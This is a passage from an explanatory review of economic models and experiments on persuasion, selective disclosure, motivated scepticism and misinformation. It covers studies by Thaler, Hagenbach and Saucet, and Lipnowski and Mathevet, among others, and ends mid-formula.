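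Thaler then let Senders pay to learn the Receiver's party. They could accept a slightly lower payoff and be certain of learning it before choosing, or take a higher payoff and learn it half the time. Between 56% and 63% of Senders paid on each political question. Fewer than half paid on neutral questions, where knowing the party should not have helped, so some Senders probably paid out of curiosity or clicked carelessly. The difference of about 18 percentage points between political and neutral questions is a better measure of how many wanted to use the information.

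Senders who paid to learn the Receiver's party chose false messages 41% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't pay. People who want to lie may also be more likely to buy this information. The main rounds give a cleaner comparison because Thaler decided at random who learned the party. In those rounds, Senders who were rewarded for being believed chose false messages 6.5 percentage points more often when they learned the party.

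Thaler listed both the tailoring of messages and the purchase of party information as hypotheses in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their experiments, so these results did not come from searching through the data. The figures above are from the 2023 version of the paper. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Thaler writes that the incentives "backfire" and that Receivers are naive about them, but no longer mentions the additional experiment or the purchase of party information.

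### Feedback that teaches the Sender

Thaler's Senders know the truth, and his Receivers have little to judge them by except prior opinion and loyalty. Many people who share false news, however, don't know that their source is bad. In *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026) studied whether reactions from other users can teach them this.

In the model, the Sender receives a signal about a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The signal is right 80% of the time if his source is reliable and 20% of the time if it is unreliable. He starts with a 60% chance of having a reliable source and never learns directly which kind he has. He can share the signal or keep quiet, but he can't alter it. The Receiver has her own signal, which is right 80% of the time, and responds to a shared post with "like" or "dislike". If he shares nothing, she posts her own view,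 so he always finds out whether she agrees with his signal.

Her best strategy is to like a post if and only if it matches her own signal. Posts from a reliable source match it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and posts from an unreliable one 32% of the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the Sender's odds of having a reliable source by about 2.1, and each disagreement divides them by the same number. One disagreement at the start lowers his belief that his source is reliable from 60% to 41%.

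Asako and colleagues compare two ways of rewarding a Sender. He gets either 1 for a like and −0.6 for a dislike, or 1 for a correct post and −0.6 for a wrong one. Staying silent earns him 0 in both cases, so he should share if his chance of success is at least 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If he is rewarded for accuracy, he needs to be at least 29% sure that his source is reliable. If he is rewarded for likes, 15% is enough, because a Receiver who is wrong herself will sometimes like a false post. A Sender rewarded for accuracy stops sharing once disagreements outnumber agreements by two, and a Sender rewarded for likes stops once they do so by three. In the long run, under either reward, Senders with reliable sources always share and the others stop.

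In this model, a reward for being liked works almost as well as a reward for being right. The result differs from Thaler's game because the Receiver has evidence of her own, which makes likes follow the truth, and because she has no group to please.

Asako and colleagues ran the game at Waseda University in Tokyo in 2025 with 295 students, using coloured balls drawn from two urns in place of news. After ten rounds of feedback, about 75% of Senders with reliable sources shared their signals, compared with 40–50% of those with unreliable ones. The theory predicts a larger gap, but people with unreliable sources kept sharing and people with reliable ones often stayed silent. Receivers behaved almost exactly as predicted, so the shortfall came from Senders learning too slowly. After one piece of feedback, many still reported a 60% chance of having a reliable source, the same as before. They learned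 least from finding that a Receiver agreed with a signal they had not shared.

Senders shared almost equally often overall whether they earned money for likes or for accuracy. A possible exception is the second half of the longer, 20-round games, where Senders with unreliable sources shared 51% of the time if paid for likes and 36% if paid for accuracy. Each figure rests on only about 30 cases, and Asako and colleagues' overall test found no effect of the kind of pay, though that test pools reliable and unreliable Senders. Senders paid for likes also thought slightly better of their sources throughout, by about 4 points, which may mean that people paid for approval are slower to notice that they are wrong.

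Asako and colleagues deliberately left politics out of their game, so adding the odds factor goes beyond their paper. Doing so shows how strong loyalty must be before it changes likes. In the first round, a shared signal is right 56% of the time. If the Receiver's own signal contradicts it, her odds that the post is right are about 0.32, so she would like a congenial post against her own evidence only if her odds factor were above 3.1. A factor of 1.25 would not change any likes. A small bias therefore may not show up in yes-or-no likes when Receivers know something about the matter, whereas a rating in percentages would pass the whole bias on to the Sender. If Receivers know nothing, even a slight preference can decide whether they like a post.

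### Ratings and likes

Independent evidence can also make the Sender honest in Thaler's game. Suppose, again going beyond the paper, that the Receiver has a probability *c* of discovering the truth before she rates the message. With *L* = 0.4, she still gives a congenial lie she has caught a rating of 0.2, because the fixed shift applies even to claims she knows to be false. In the low state, a lie then earns the Sender *g*(1 − 0.8*c*) on average and the truth earns *t* + 0.8*g*. If she discovers the truth at least a quarter of the time, honesty earns more than lying at every reward. Above a quarter, a larger reward increases the advantage of honesty instead of reducing it. With a bias of 0.09, the earlier estimate for a typical partisan, the threshold falls to about 5%.

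A platform that wants to reward credibility would therefore do better to count ratings from people who have checked the claim, or to pay out after a fact-check, than to count everyone's first reaction. It could also withhold information about the audience. In Thaler's first experiment, paid Senders who didn't know the Receiver's party sent false messages about 7 points less often than those who knew the false answer would please the Receiver. In the second experiment, the difference was about 10 points. Withholding this information would depart from the usual practice of giving publishers detailed figures on who reads them.

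In a third group of the first experiment, Senders earned more if the Receiver judged them more truthful over the whole experiment than a rival Sender. This incentive had no significant effect on how often they lied, and the Receiver's party mattered less. The estimates are noisy, and Receivers saw the correct answers only at the end, so Senders could not build a reputation for being right. Thaler points out that repeated dealings could discourage flattery or encourage it, since Receivers might learn to distrust a flatterer or keep returning to one.

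The people in these experiments also had to guess what others find convincing, and they may guess differently elsewhere. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) found that people generally believe truthful messages are more persuasive than lies. Senders who recorded true and false videos about news events shared this belief, but they were wrong. Someone who believes this would respond to a reward for being believed by telling the truth. Thaler's Senders lied most when the falsehood obviously appealed to the audience, and most of them still told the truth more often than not.

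The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Ten of the 750 participants won a bonus of either $10 or $100, and one randomly chosen answer set their chance of the larger sum. Even if a lie raised the rating by the 30 points that Senders expected, it was worth only about three cents per question. The incentive to be honest was small too, because lying to a stranger about a statistic carried no risk of exposure. In the model, *g* matters relative to *t*, and both are different for a journalist with a career to lose than for an anonymous volunteer. The experiments show fairly convincingly which way the reward pushes people when only conscience discourages lying, but they don't show how strongly it would affect a newspaper.

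Evidence from professionals suggests that pressure to please an audience may change what they write without making it false. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), participants included academic researchers who described research findings to policymakers. Incentives to persuade made communicators 25–29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers, which gave them room to slant. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (2025), Serra-Garcia paid freelance professionals to attract attention to scientific findings, a reward closer to a "like" than to a credibility rating. They passed on significantly less information but made no more factual errors. Thaler's Senders could choose only between one true message and one false one, so they could not slant or omit information while staying truthful.

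## What do senders leave out when they cannot lie?

A Sender who can't lie, or who fears being caught, can still leave out part of the truth. In a disclosure game whose Receivers only want to be right, he gains nothing by withholding evidence, because they assume the worst about whatever he withholds. But a loyal Receiver may be unwilling to assume the worst about her own side.

### Why silence gives the Sender away

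A minister has a report that grades one of his policies from 1 (failure) to 5 (success). All five grades are equally likely. He can publish the report or withhold it, and he wants the public to believe that the grade is high. The public wants to guess the grade as accurately as it can, so it guesses the average of the grades it considers possible.

If the minister never published, the audience would guess 3. A minister with a 4 or a 5 does better by publishing, so silence comes to mean a 1, a 2 or a 3, and the audience's guess after silence drops to 2. A minister with a 3 then publishes too, which lowers the guess to 1.5 and gives a minister with a 2 a reason to publish. Only a minister with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the audience takes silence to mean a 1.

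The argument works for any number of grades. If several grades stay hidden together, the Receiver guesses their average, and a minister with the best of them gains by proving their grade. So no two grades can stay hidden together in equilibrium. Economists credit this unravelling result to Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and to Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*.

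Vague statements unravel in the same way. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) give the example of a student who claims to be in the top ten. A student ranked ninth would have said "top nine", so the listener should conclude that this one ranked tenth. They call a belief sceptical if, among the states the Sender's message allows, it puts all its weight on the one he would least like to admit.

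### When silence has an innocent explanation

In real markets, sellers often stay silent without being penalized for it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives two standard reasons: disclosure may be costly, and the Sender may have nothing to disclose.

Suppose publishing costs the minister 0.6 of a grade. If the Receiver reads silence as a 1, a minister with a 2 still publishes, because he is left with 1.4. But there is also a second equilibrium, in which ministers with a 1 or a 2 both stay silent. The Receiver then guesses 1.5 after silence, which is better for a minister with a 2 than the 1.4 he would get by publishing. If publishing costs more than a whole grade, full disclosure is impossible. In general, according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure can survive exactly when the cost never exceeds what the Sender gains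 by not being taken for the worst type.

The economist Ronald Dye analysed the case of a Sender who may have no evidence. If there is an even chance that the minister never received a report, the Receiver can't treat his silence as proof of failure. Ministers with a 1 or a 2 now hide their reports, and she guesses 2.57 after silence. If the chance that he has a report rises to 90%, only a minister with a 1 hides it, and she guesses 1.71. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones. Hagenbach and Saucet cite two laboratory studies that found less unravelling when Senders were less likely to have information.

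### A Receiver who won't think the worst

In all these cases, the Receiver draws the conclusion that the silence justifies. Hagenbach and Saucet also model a Receiver who wants the grade to be high. She still loses the square of her error, but she gains α times the grade she expects. Her best guess is the sceptical guess plus α/2, up to the highest grade the message allows. This is the fixed shift from Thaler's model, except that hard evidence limits it. She guesses 2 if the message proves that the grade is 2, but she can guess above the sceptical guess if the Sender stays silent.

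Hagenbach and Saucet don't work out how a Sender would exploit this, but the minister example shows what would happen if the Receiver supported his party. If only ministers with a 1 stay silent, she guesses 1 + *d*, where *d* is her shift, so a minister with a 2 publishes only if *d* is at most 1. Her loyalty has the same effect on him as a publication cost of *d*, because she adds *d* to her guess only if he stays silent. At *d* = 0.6 there are again two equilibria, one with full disclosure and one in which ministers with a 1 or a 2 both hide. Above 1, full disclosure is impossible. At 2, all ministers can stay silent, because she guesses 5 and even a perfect report couldn't raise her opinion.

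The result differs if loyalty multiplies the Receiver's odds. If every minister has a report and only those with a 1 withhold it, silence proves the grade is 1, and the multiplier can't change her belief. Full disclosure therefore holds however loyal she is. But if some ministers have no report, even a small multiplier can matter. Suppose one in ten has none, and her loyalty makes each grade weigh 1.25 times as much as the grade below. An impartial Receiver guesses 1.71 after silence, so a minister with a 2 publishes. A loyal Receiver guesses 2.16, so he hides his report. Once she allows for this, her guess settles at 2.10, and he still prefers to hide it.

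If the Sender belongs to the opposition and wants her to guess low, his silence suggests that her party's policy did well. That conclusion favors her party, so her loyalty gives her no reason to resist it. She should therefore forgive her own side's omissions more readily than the other side's.

### Scepticism that hurts and scepticism that flatters

Hagenbach and Saucet tested this asymmetry with a state about the Receiver herself. They recruited 464 people, mostly students at the Technical University of Berlin, for online sessions. Everyone first spent 15 minutes on 15 Raven matrices, pattern puzzles common in intelligence tests.

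Each Receiver then played ten games with changing partners and no feedback. In half the treatments, the state was her rank in the puzzle test, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), compared with four people drawn at random from 99 earlier test-takers. In the neutral treatments, it was the rank of a random number. The Sender saw the rank and could send any run of consecutive numbers that included it, such as "1, 2 or 3". He didn't know what the number stood for, so he couldn't have been trying to spare her feelings. The Receiver guessed the rank. In the one game selected for payment, she earned €5 minus €1 for each place her guess was off.

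The Sender's goal also varied, and she knew what it was. In some treatments he earned more when she guessed a high number, so he had a reason to hide good ranks, and the sceptical reading of a vague message was the flattering one. In the others he earned more when she guessed a low number, so he had a reason to hide bad ranks, and the sceptical reading of "1, 2 or 3" was that she had come third.

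Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, with 1 for the sceptical guess and 0 for the guess furthest from it that the message allowed. For example, after "1, 2 or 3" from a Sender who hid bad ranks, a guess of 3 scores 1, a guess of 2 scores 0.5 and a guess of 1 scores 0. The table gives the average scores for 200 Receivers, who made 1,605 guesses consistent with the vague messages they received.

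| What the Sender wanted to hide | Rank of a random number | Her own test rank |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranks (scepticism flatters her) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Bad ranks (scepticism hurts her) | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When scepticism hurt Receivers, it dropped by 0.109 (standard error 0.036). When it flattered them, it rose by 0.048 (standard error 0.050), which wasn't statistically significant. When Senders wanted to hide Receivers' own bad ranks, Receivers were less sceptical of messages whose sceptical reading was a rank of 4 or 5 than of those whose sceptical reading was 2 or 3. Concluding that the rank is 5 from the vaguest possible message, "1, 2, 3, 4 or 5", takes the longest chain of reasoning. When Senders hid bad ranks, 24% of Receivers reached that conclusion at least once when the rank was a random number, compared with 4% when it was their own test rank.

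Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that scepticism didn't rise when it was flattering because these Receivers were already reasoning as far as they could. That is possible, although 0.64 is well below 1. There are signs of a motive even here, because Receivers made the sceptical guess more often when the alternative was to believe they had come fourth or fifth.

When Senders hid bad ranks, Receivers fell 0.42 short of full scepticism even if they were guessing the rank of a random number and their ego was not at stake. Ego added 0.11, about a fifth of the total shortfall. A Sender who hides bad news can therefore expect some credulity from anybody and a little more from people whom the news would hurt.

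Another explanation is that Receivers who thought they had done well in the test had an honest reason to doubt that they ranked fifth. Their opinions wouldn't matter if every Sender followed the equilibrium strategy. But Senders sent the simplest revealing message ("at least 3", say, when the number was 3 and they wanted a high guess) only about 70% of the time, so Receivers could reasonably give some weight to their own impressions. Hagenbach and Saucet therefore removed the most confident Receivers, and the drop remained. This weakens the explanation, though Little's proof that priors can have the same effect as motives still applies to any remaining Receiver who thought she had scored well.

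In the version published in 2025, Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models of what such a Receiver does. In one, she makes the sceptical inference and then adjusts her belief to suit herself. In the other, she reasons step by step and stops early if she dislikes where the reasoning leads. Spelling out that a Sender with good news would have published it may help a Receiver who stops early, but it should achieve little with one who has already worked that out and adjusted her belief.

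### From ego to group

This experiment shows that people are less sceptical of an omission when scepticism would lower their opinion of their own intelligence, but the result may not extend to news that would embarrass their party, religion or country.

There are reasons to expect a similar effect. In the models, beliefs about oneself and beliefs about one's group enter the Receiver's payoff in the same way. Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* also found that partisans gave more credit to a source when its message suited their party, and judging a source is close to judging why a Sender is silent. But the computer in Thaler's experiment never withheld anything, so subjects never had to interpret silence.

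The effect could also be larger or smaller for groups. A partisan may never think of the unwelcome inference herself, but supporters of the other party will point it out to her. She also has years of practice at suspecting rivals, so she may become more sceptical when scepticism flatters her group, even though the Berlin students did not when it flattered them. She may also sincerely trust her own party's spokesman to publish bad news, and so take his silence as a sign that there isn't any. She would make that mistake even if she cared only about accuracy.

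### True reports and a false picture

In many conversations, the problem is a stream of true reports that somebody has selected, rather than a single silent Sender. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay by Zack Davis on the website LessWrong, illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. The Receiver thinks that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Somebody flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

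A true report of three heads from ten flips can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose which flips to report. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so three heads multiply the odds that it does by 2³. If he decided in advance to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 0.89. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are then 2⁷ to 2³, or 16 to 1, in favour of tails, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.06.

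A Receiver who knows the reporter's rule isn't misled on average, but one who is mistaken about it can be badly misled. Davis doesn't consider a Receiver who is unsure of the rule, but Bayes' rule applies to her too. If she thinks the reporter is equally likely to have chosen three flips at random or to report only heads, the odds come to about 1.05 to 1, so she has learned almost nothing from three true statements. A Receiver who hopes that the coin favours heads would like to believe that the reporter chose at random, and Hagenbach and Saucet's results suggest that she may overestimate the chance that he did.

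A trusted reporter with enough material can make almost any claim look true by choosing what to report. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips it produces about a hundred tails, and a reporter who mentions only those can make the coin look heavily biased towards tails.

Selective reporting is a worse problem when everyone in a group faces the same pressure, because no single reporter's selection stands out. Davis describes a city in which a third of all facts favour the Greens, a third the Blues and a third neither side. Anyone who mentions more than one blue fact for every three green ones loses friends and promotions. Given nine relevant facts, three of each kind, a careful resident therefore reports all the green and neutral ones but only one blue one.

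Suppose that each green fact doubles the odds of the Green position, each blue fact halves them, and all nine facts together leave the odds even. A listener who takes one resident's report as a fair sample hears three green facts and one blue one, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If she hears three residents who each mention a different blue fact, and she counts every mention as new evidence, she gets nine green facts and three blue ones, or odds of 64 to 1. Nobody has lied to her, and she has heard all nine facts. If she had counted each fact only once, she would have arrived at even odds.

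Davis measures the damage by how evenly people spread their attention over the facts, and finds little. Perfectly even attention to nine facts scores 3.17, careful residents score 3.03, and partisans who never mention a blue fact score 2.58. But the score is the same whether or not the neglected facts all favour one side, and it understates the harm when listeners treat frequent mention as strong evidence. Davis also warns that the assumptions are invented and could be skewed towards the conclusion.

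In *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024), people share news selectively to show their worldview, and beliefs become more polarised if Receivers ignore this selection. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), group members pass evidence down a chain and can omit pieces but not invent them. Receivers allow for the omissions, but selection still gets worse as the chain becomes more reliable. If messages rarely get lost, a missing piece probably means that somebody suppressed it. Each piece passed on also implies another stretch of suppressed pieces before it, so only the most favourable pieces are worth passing on.

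Davis proposes that speakers announce what they leave out, because a listener who knows the filter can correct for it ("blatant cherry-picking is the best kind"). A commenter on the essay objects that new subjects become contentious all the time, and someone who announces a policy of silence on a subject just as it becomes contentious may get into trouble for the announcement. The remedy also requires listeners who will draw unwelcome conclusions about what was left out. Hagenbach and Saucet's Receivers knew exactly what their Senders wanted, but were still less sceptical when scepticism led to unwelcome conclusions.

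### Keeping quiet to avoid an argument

The Green residents keep quiet because others punish them. Some people keep quiet simply because they dislike open disagreement. Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026), in *Disliking to disagree*, cite a 2020 survey in which 62% of Americans agreed that the political climate kept them from saying things they believed. In their model, the Sender and Receiver start with different, openly known opinions, and the Receiver wants only the truth. The Sender may or may not have evidence, as in Dye's model. He wants to minimise the disagreement she perceives, which is her estimate of how far apart their opinions would be if she had seen everything he has.

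In an example with made-up numbers, a Receiver is fairly sure that a new law neither created nor destroyed jobs. The Sender thinks it created 6,000, but he is less sure. There is a 50% chance that he has seen a study of the question. The margins of error are such that a study moves the Sender's estimate halfway to its result and the Receiver's estimate a fifth of the way.

If the study finds that the law destroyed 10,000 jobs, both end up believing that it destroyed 2,000. They then agree, so he shows it to her. If the study finds that the law created 20,000 jobs, he ends up believing that it created 13,000 and she ends up at 4,000. Their disagreement grows from 6,000 to 9,000, so he conceals the study even though it supports his view. If he says nothing, she estimates their disagreement at about 6,300, since he may have seen no study or may be hiding one that would widen the gap. He therefore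 shows her any study with a result between about 31,000 jobs lost and 11,000 gained, and conceals the rest.

Khalmetski and colleagues call this range an opinion corridor. They prove that its centre lies nearer to the opinion of whichever player is more confident, because new facts move that player less. A confident audience therefore tends to hear what it already thinks, while a confident Sender is more likely to tell the audience something new. If the two are equally confident, any study brings them closer, so the Sender discloses everything.

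In the model, two people communicate better when their opinions start far apart than when they nearly agree. If their opinions differ a lot, the Receiver assumes considerable disagreement even when the Sender keeps quiet, so the Sender gains little by staying silent. If they nearly agree, silence preserves the impression of agreement, and a surprising fact would weaken it. But Senders prefer audiences who already share their opinions, so if they choose their own listeners, they choose the people they will tell the least. Receivers who also dislike disagreement choose Senders who share their opinions. An echo chamber can therefore form without anybody preferring false beliefs.

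These results depend on the Sender caring about how much disagreement the Receiver sees. If he cares instead about how far her belief actually is from his, he wants to move it closer. After seeing the study that finds 20,000 new jobs, he estimates 13,000. Her estimate rises to 4,000 if he shows her the study and stays near zero if he hides it, so he shows it. Khalmetski and colleagues prove that a Sender of this kind, if he is no more confident than the Receiver, discloses extreme findings and hides some moderate ones. She then learns more from Senders whose initial beliefs are close to hers. An adviser who wants his client to decide well and an adviser who wants her to like him may therefore leave out opposite kinds of evidence.

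### What a chatroom passes on

Private chat groups combine both motives. In *When Truth Does Not Take on Its Shoes*, Liu (2025) models groups of people who also know one another offline. When a message arrives, each member can dispute it, endorse it or say nothing, and then decides whether to forward it to another group.

Her response balances her own opinion against what she thinks the others believe. Disputing counts as 0, silence as 0.5 and endorsing as 1. Her loss is the distance between her response and the probability she gives to the message being true, plus λ times the distance between her response and the average probability she thinks the others give it. λ is her sensitivity to peer pressure. Suppose she gives the message a probability of 0.1. With λ = 1, she disputes it if the others' average is below 0.4 and otherwise stays silent. With λ = 2, she disputes it only if their average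 is below 0.325, and she endorses it if their average is above 0.875, even though she thinks it is probably false.

Members deciding whether to forward the message treat a lack of objections as a sign that it is credible. A member may forward it without believing it, but only if few enough members have disputed it and it would bring the recipients' worldviews closer to her own.

In one of Liu's examples, a woman who thinks her party's cause has a 0.7 probability of being right considers forwarding news that is twice as likely to be true if the cause is right. One friend puts the probability at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. The news would move the first friend to 0.95, further from her, and the second to 0.33, closer to her. The total distance between their beliefs and hers would fall from 0.70 to 0.61, so she forwards it. If three friends were at 0.9, the total would rise from 1.10 to 1.11, so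 she would not.

Liu concludes that polarised groups spread messages more readily than like-minded ones. Liu also argues that teaching people to spot falsehoods won't stop misinformation in groups where members who spot it stay silent, and that making disagreement safe may help more. These are predictions from a model, with no data on real groups. The model also assumes that recipients fully accept whatever reaches them, which probably exaggerates how much messages influence them.

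The woman makes the same calculation whether or not the news is true. If it is true, the friend at 0.2 would learn the most from it, but never hears it once the group contains three friends who already agree with the cause.

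## Should a well-meaning adviser tell such a receiver everything?

The Senders so far mostly wanted something for themselves, such as votes, approval or an easy conversation. Now suppose the Sender wants only what is good for the Receiver. If she cares only about being right, Blackwell's theorem applies and he should tell her everything. If some beliefs hurt her whatever she does with them, he has to weigh that hurt against how useful the facts are to her. She updates by Bayes' rule here, so he can't talk her into a comfortable belief without grounds, as he might if she distorted the evidence herself.

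### Disliking information and wanting it anyway

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, work out what a well-meaning adviser should do if he can commit to a reporting rule before he learns the facts. They imagine a job candidate who could find out, five minutes before giving a talk, whether the slides contain embarrassing typos. Without a laptop, the candidate would rather not know, because the knowledge would only be a distraction, but a candidate with a laptop can fix the slides and so wants to know. The candidate dislikes the information for its own sake in both cases, but with a laptop its usefulness outweighs the dislike.

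A simple model shows when a Receiver who dislikes information for its own sake still wants it. The state is 0 or 1, and she believes with probability *p* that it is 1. She guesses the state and loses the square of her error. Her best guess is *p*, which gives an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*). This loss is largest when *p* is 1/2 and zero when she is certain. Suppose she also enjoys uncertainty, which adds *h* times *p*(1 − *p*) to her payoff. Her total payoff is then (*h* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). If *h* is between 0 and 1, she wants all the information, because the benefit of a better guess outweighs the loss of uncertainty. If *h* is above 1, she wants none.

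An adviser should tell everything to people who like information when its practical value is taken into account. This includes everyone who likes information for its own sake, since being able to use it only adds to its appeal. He should tell nothing to people who dislike information even when its practical value is taken into account. The remaining people dislike information for its own sake but need some of it. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that for all of them, the adviser can do as well as possible by recommending an action and saying nothing more. For example, a doctor can tell a patient to change her diet without telling her the odds that she is ill.

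Lipnowski and Mathevet show that under the best rule, the Receiver will still follow a recommendation that replaces the full report, but their proof relies on the adviser and the Receiver wanting the same thing. Under other rules, a recommendation can fail. In one of their examples, a Receiver chooses action 1 when she is unsure and action 0 when she is nearly sure either way. Her prior is 0.6, and a report would move her to 0.1 or 0.9, so she would choose 0 after any report. But if the adviser only says "choose 0", she hears the same words in every case and learns nothing, so she stays at 0.6 and chooses 1.

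A recommendation without reasons could also spare a loyal Receiver. If a tannery that a town is proud of has fouled the wells, an inspector could tell people to boil their water without saying why. This works only if the action doesn't reveal the reason. In the guessing model above, the best recommendation is to guess the true state, which reveals everything. In the published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) connect the result to the debate about laws that require sellers or doctors to disclose details. Good advice may serve some people better than the details.

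Telling her only good news would not work, because she would take silence for bad news. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a patient who would like to hear that she is healthy but would rather not be certain that she is ill, since no available treatment fully suits the illness. In one version of their example, healthy and ill are equally likely, and a drastic lifestyle change goes 60% of the way to what an ill patient needs. If she also enjoys uncertainty, with *h* = 1/2, then under their formula the doctor should recommend the drastic change to every ill patient and about 18% of healthy ones. A patient who hears this recommendation is ill with probability 0.85, so ill patients keep some hope, but the doctor alarms some healthy patients for no medical reason.

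### A payoff proportional to belief cancels out

Suppose the Receiver also gets an identity payoff of *S* × *p*, where *p* is her belief in a claim that flatters her group. Her prior is 0.4, *S* is 10, and her accuracy weight is 1. If the adviser tells her the truth, she becomes certain of the claim 40% of the time and gets 10, and becomes certain that it is false 60% of the time and gets nothing, so her average identity payoff is 4. If he stays silent, her belief stays at 0.4 and she also gets 4. Every other reporting rule gives the same average, because a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior.

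Her accuracy does depend on the rule. Her expected squared error is 0.24 if he says nothing and zero if he tells the truth, so the truth is better for her by 0.24. The gain would be the same for a fervent loyalist with an *S* of 1,000, because the pain of bad news and the pleasure of good news cancel out on average when the adviser is honest.

The answer therefore depends on the shape of her payoff. Suppose we plot her total payoff against her belief and draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve, where she is certain. Full truth always leaves her at one end or the other, so her average payoff is the height of this line at her prior. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, which Lipnowski and Mathevet extend to Receivers with feelings, full truth is best exactly when the curve never rises above the line. The accuracy payoff lies below its own line by *p*(1 − *p*). A proportional identity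 payoff adds a straight line, so it doesn't change the comparison. To justify withholding anything, the identity payoff must rise above its own line by more than *p*(1 − *p*) at some belief, which requires a concave bend, a kink or a jump.

In an earlier example, the Receiver got *S* only while she thought the flattering claim more likely true than not. Suppose that an even chance is enough. At a belief of 1/2, her identity payoff is then *S*, which is *S*/2 above the straight line, while her accuracy payoff is 1/4 below its own line. The adviser should therefore withhold something once *S* is above 1/2. If her prior is 0.3, his best rule leaves her belief at either 0 or 1/2. He says "as likely as not" whenever the claim is true and 3/7 of the time when it is false. This is the same investigation that Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chose for his own benefit, although the adviser here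 is acting only for the Receiver's.

### When changing her mind hurts

People often find it painful to give up a belief, whatever the belief is. Lipnowski and Mathevet model this with a politician who must decide whether to take the country to war. Before deciding, she chooses how much expert information to seek and then must announce what she believes. She campaigned on her prior, so the further her announced belief moves from it, the more she looks like a flip-flopper. She loses *k* times the distance between her new belief and her prior, in addition to her loss from deciding badly.

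They prove that she should seek either full information or none. On each side of her prior, the hurt grows in proportion to the distance, so if it is worth moving her belief at all, it is worth moving it all the way to 0 or 1. They also show that she should learn everything when *k* is below a cutoff and nothing when it is above.

When her loss from inaccuracy is squared error, the truth is better for her if *k* is below 1/2. Suppose her prior is 0.2. The truth moves her belief by 0.8 with probability 0.2 and by 0.2 with probability 0.8, an average of 0.32, so her expected loss from hearing it is 0.32*k*. Silence leaves her with an expected squared error of 0.16. At a prior of *x*, the two losses are 2*kx*(1 − *x*) and *x*(1 − *x*), so the cutoff is 1/2 at any prior. Under other loss functions, the cutoff can depend on the prior. If she has to choose yes or no and loses 1 when she is wrong,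 it is 1 at a prior of 0.5 and about 0.56 at a prior of 0.9.

In Thaler's experiments, the ratio of identity weight to accuracy weight was far below 1/2, even for the strongest partisans. The comparison is loose because he measured how far people shade a rating, not how much changing their minds hurts. If the two quantities are at all similar, an adviser should nearly always tell partisans the truth on questions where they have a reasonable stake in being right.

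### Comfort at the group's position

In the dissonance model, the Receiver is most comfortable with what she already believes. A loyal Receiver is more likely to find comfort in what her group believes. The following steps extend Lipnowski and Mathevet's model by setting her loss to her squared error plus *k* times the distance between her belief and the group's position *g*.

If the group is certain, so that *g* is 0 or 1, telling the full truth is always best. The receiver's distance from a group position of 1 is 1 − *p*, which is linear in her belief *p*, so it cancels out as before. An adviser should therefore be completely frank with a member of a dogmatic sect, however painful she would find dissent.

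A group with a moderate position is different because the hurt then has a kink at that position, *g*. The straight-line test again gives a cutoff of 1/2, for any *g* between 0 and 1. Below the cutoff, the adviser should tell the whole truth. Above it, he should move her belief from her prior either to the group's position or to certainty in the opposite direction. For example, if the group's position is 0.8 and her prior is 0.5, the best rule leaves her at either 0 or 0.8.

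Of 200 claims, 100 are true and 100 are false. The adviser says "probably" about all 100 true ones and 25 of the false ones, so "probably" is right 80% of the time. He tells her outright that the other 75 are false. With *k* = 1, her average loss is 0.4 under this rule, 0.5 under the full truth and 0.55 under silence. She never learns for certain that a claim is true, because certainty would take her past her group. She still gets most of the bad news, because if he hid more than 25 of the false claims, "probably" would be right less than 80% of the time. Complete silence is best only if her prior already matches the group's position, as in the original dissonance case.

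These answers depend on the assumption that each step away from the group hurts as much as the last. If the hurt instead grows with the square of the distance, it equals *k*(*p*² − 2*gp* + *g*²). The group's position *g* then appears only in a constant and in a term proportional to her belief *p*, so it has no effect on the best rule. The full truth is best if *k* is below 1 and silence is best if *k* is above 1, even for the dogmatic sect. The experiments described earlier measured the strength of loyalty but don't show which of these curves is right.

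### An adviser who can't keep quiet

All of these rules require the adviser to commit to them before learning the facts. Lipnowski and Mathevet have in mind regulators, who set disclosure rules without knowing the individual cases, and doctors who must by law show patients their test results and so can choose only which tests to run. A friend who already knows the facts has made no such commitment.

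Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, study an adviser in this position. As Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005) recount in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, a patient is waiting for an operation that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and she has no decision to make. Some patients want to know which it is and others would rather wait. The patient can show the doctor which kind she is, and the doctor, who cares only about her welfare, can prove what he tells her. If she would rather wait and gives the low-risk operation a probability *p*, her feelings beforehand are worth

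*ap* − *b*(*p* − 1/2)².

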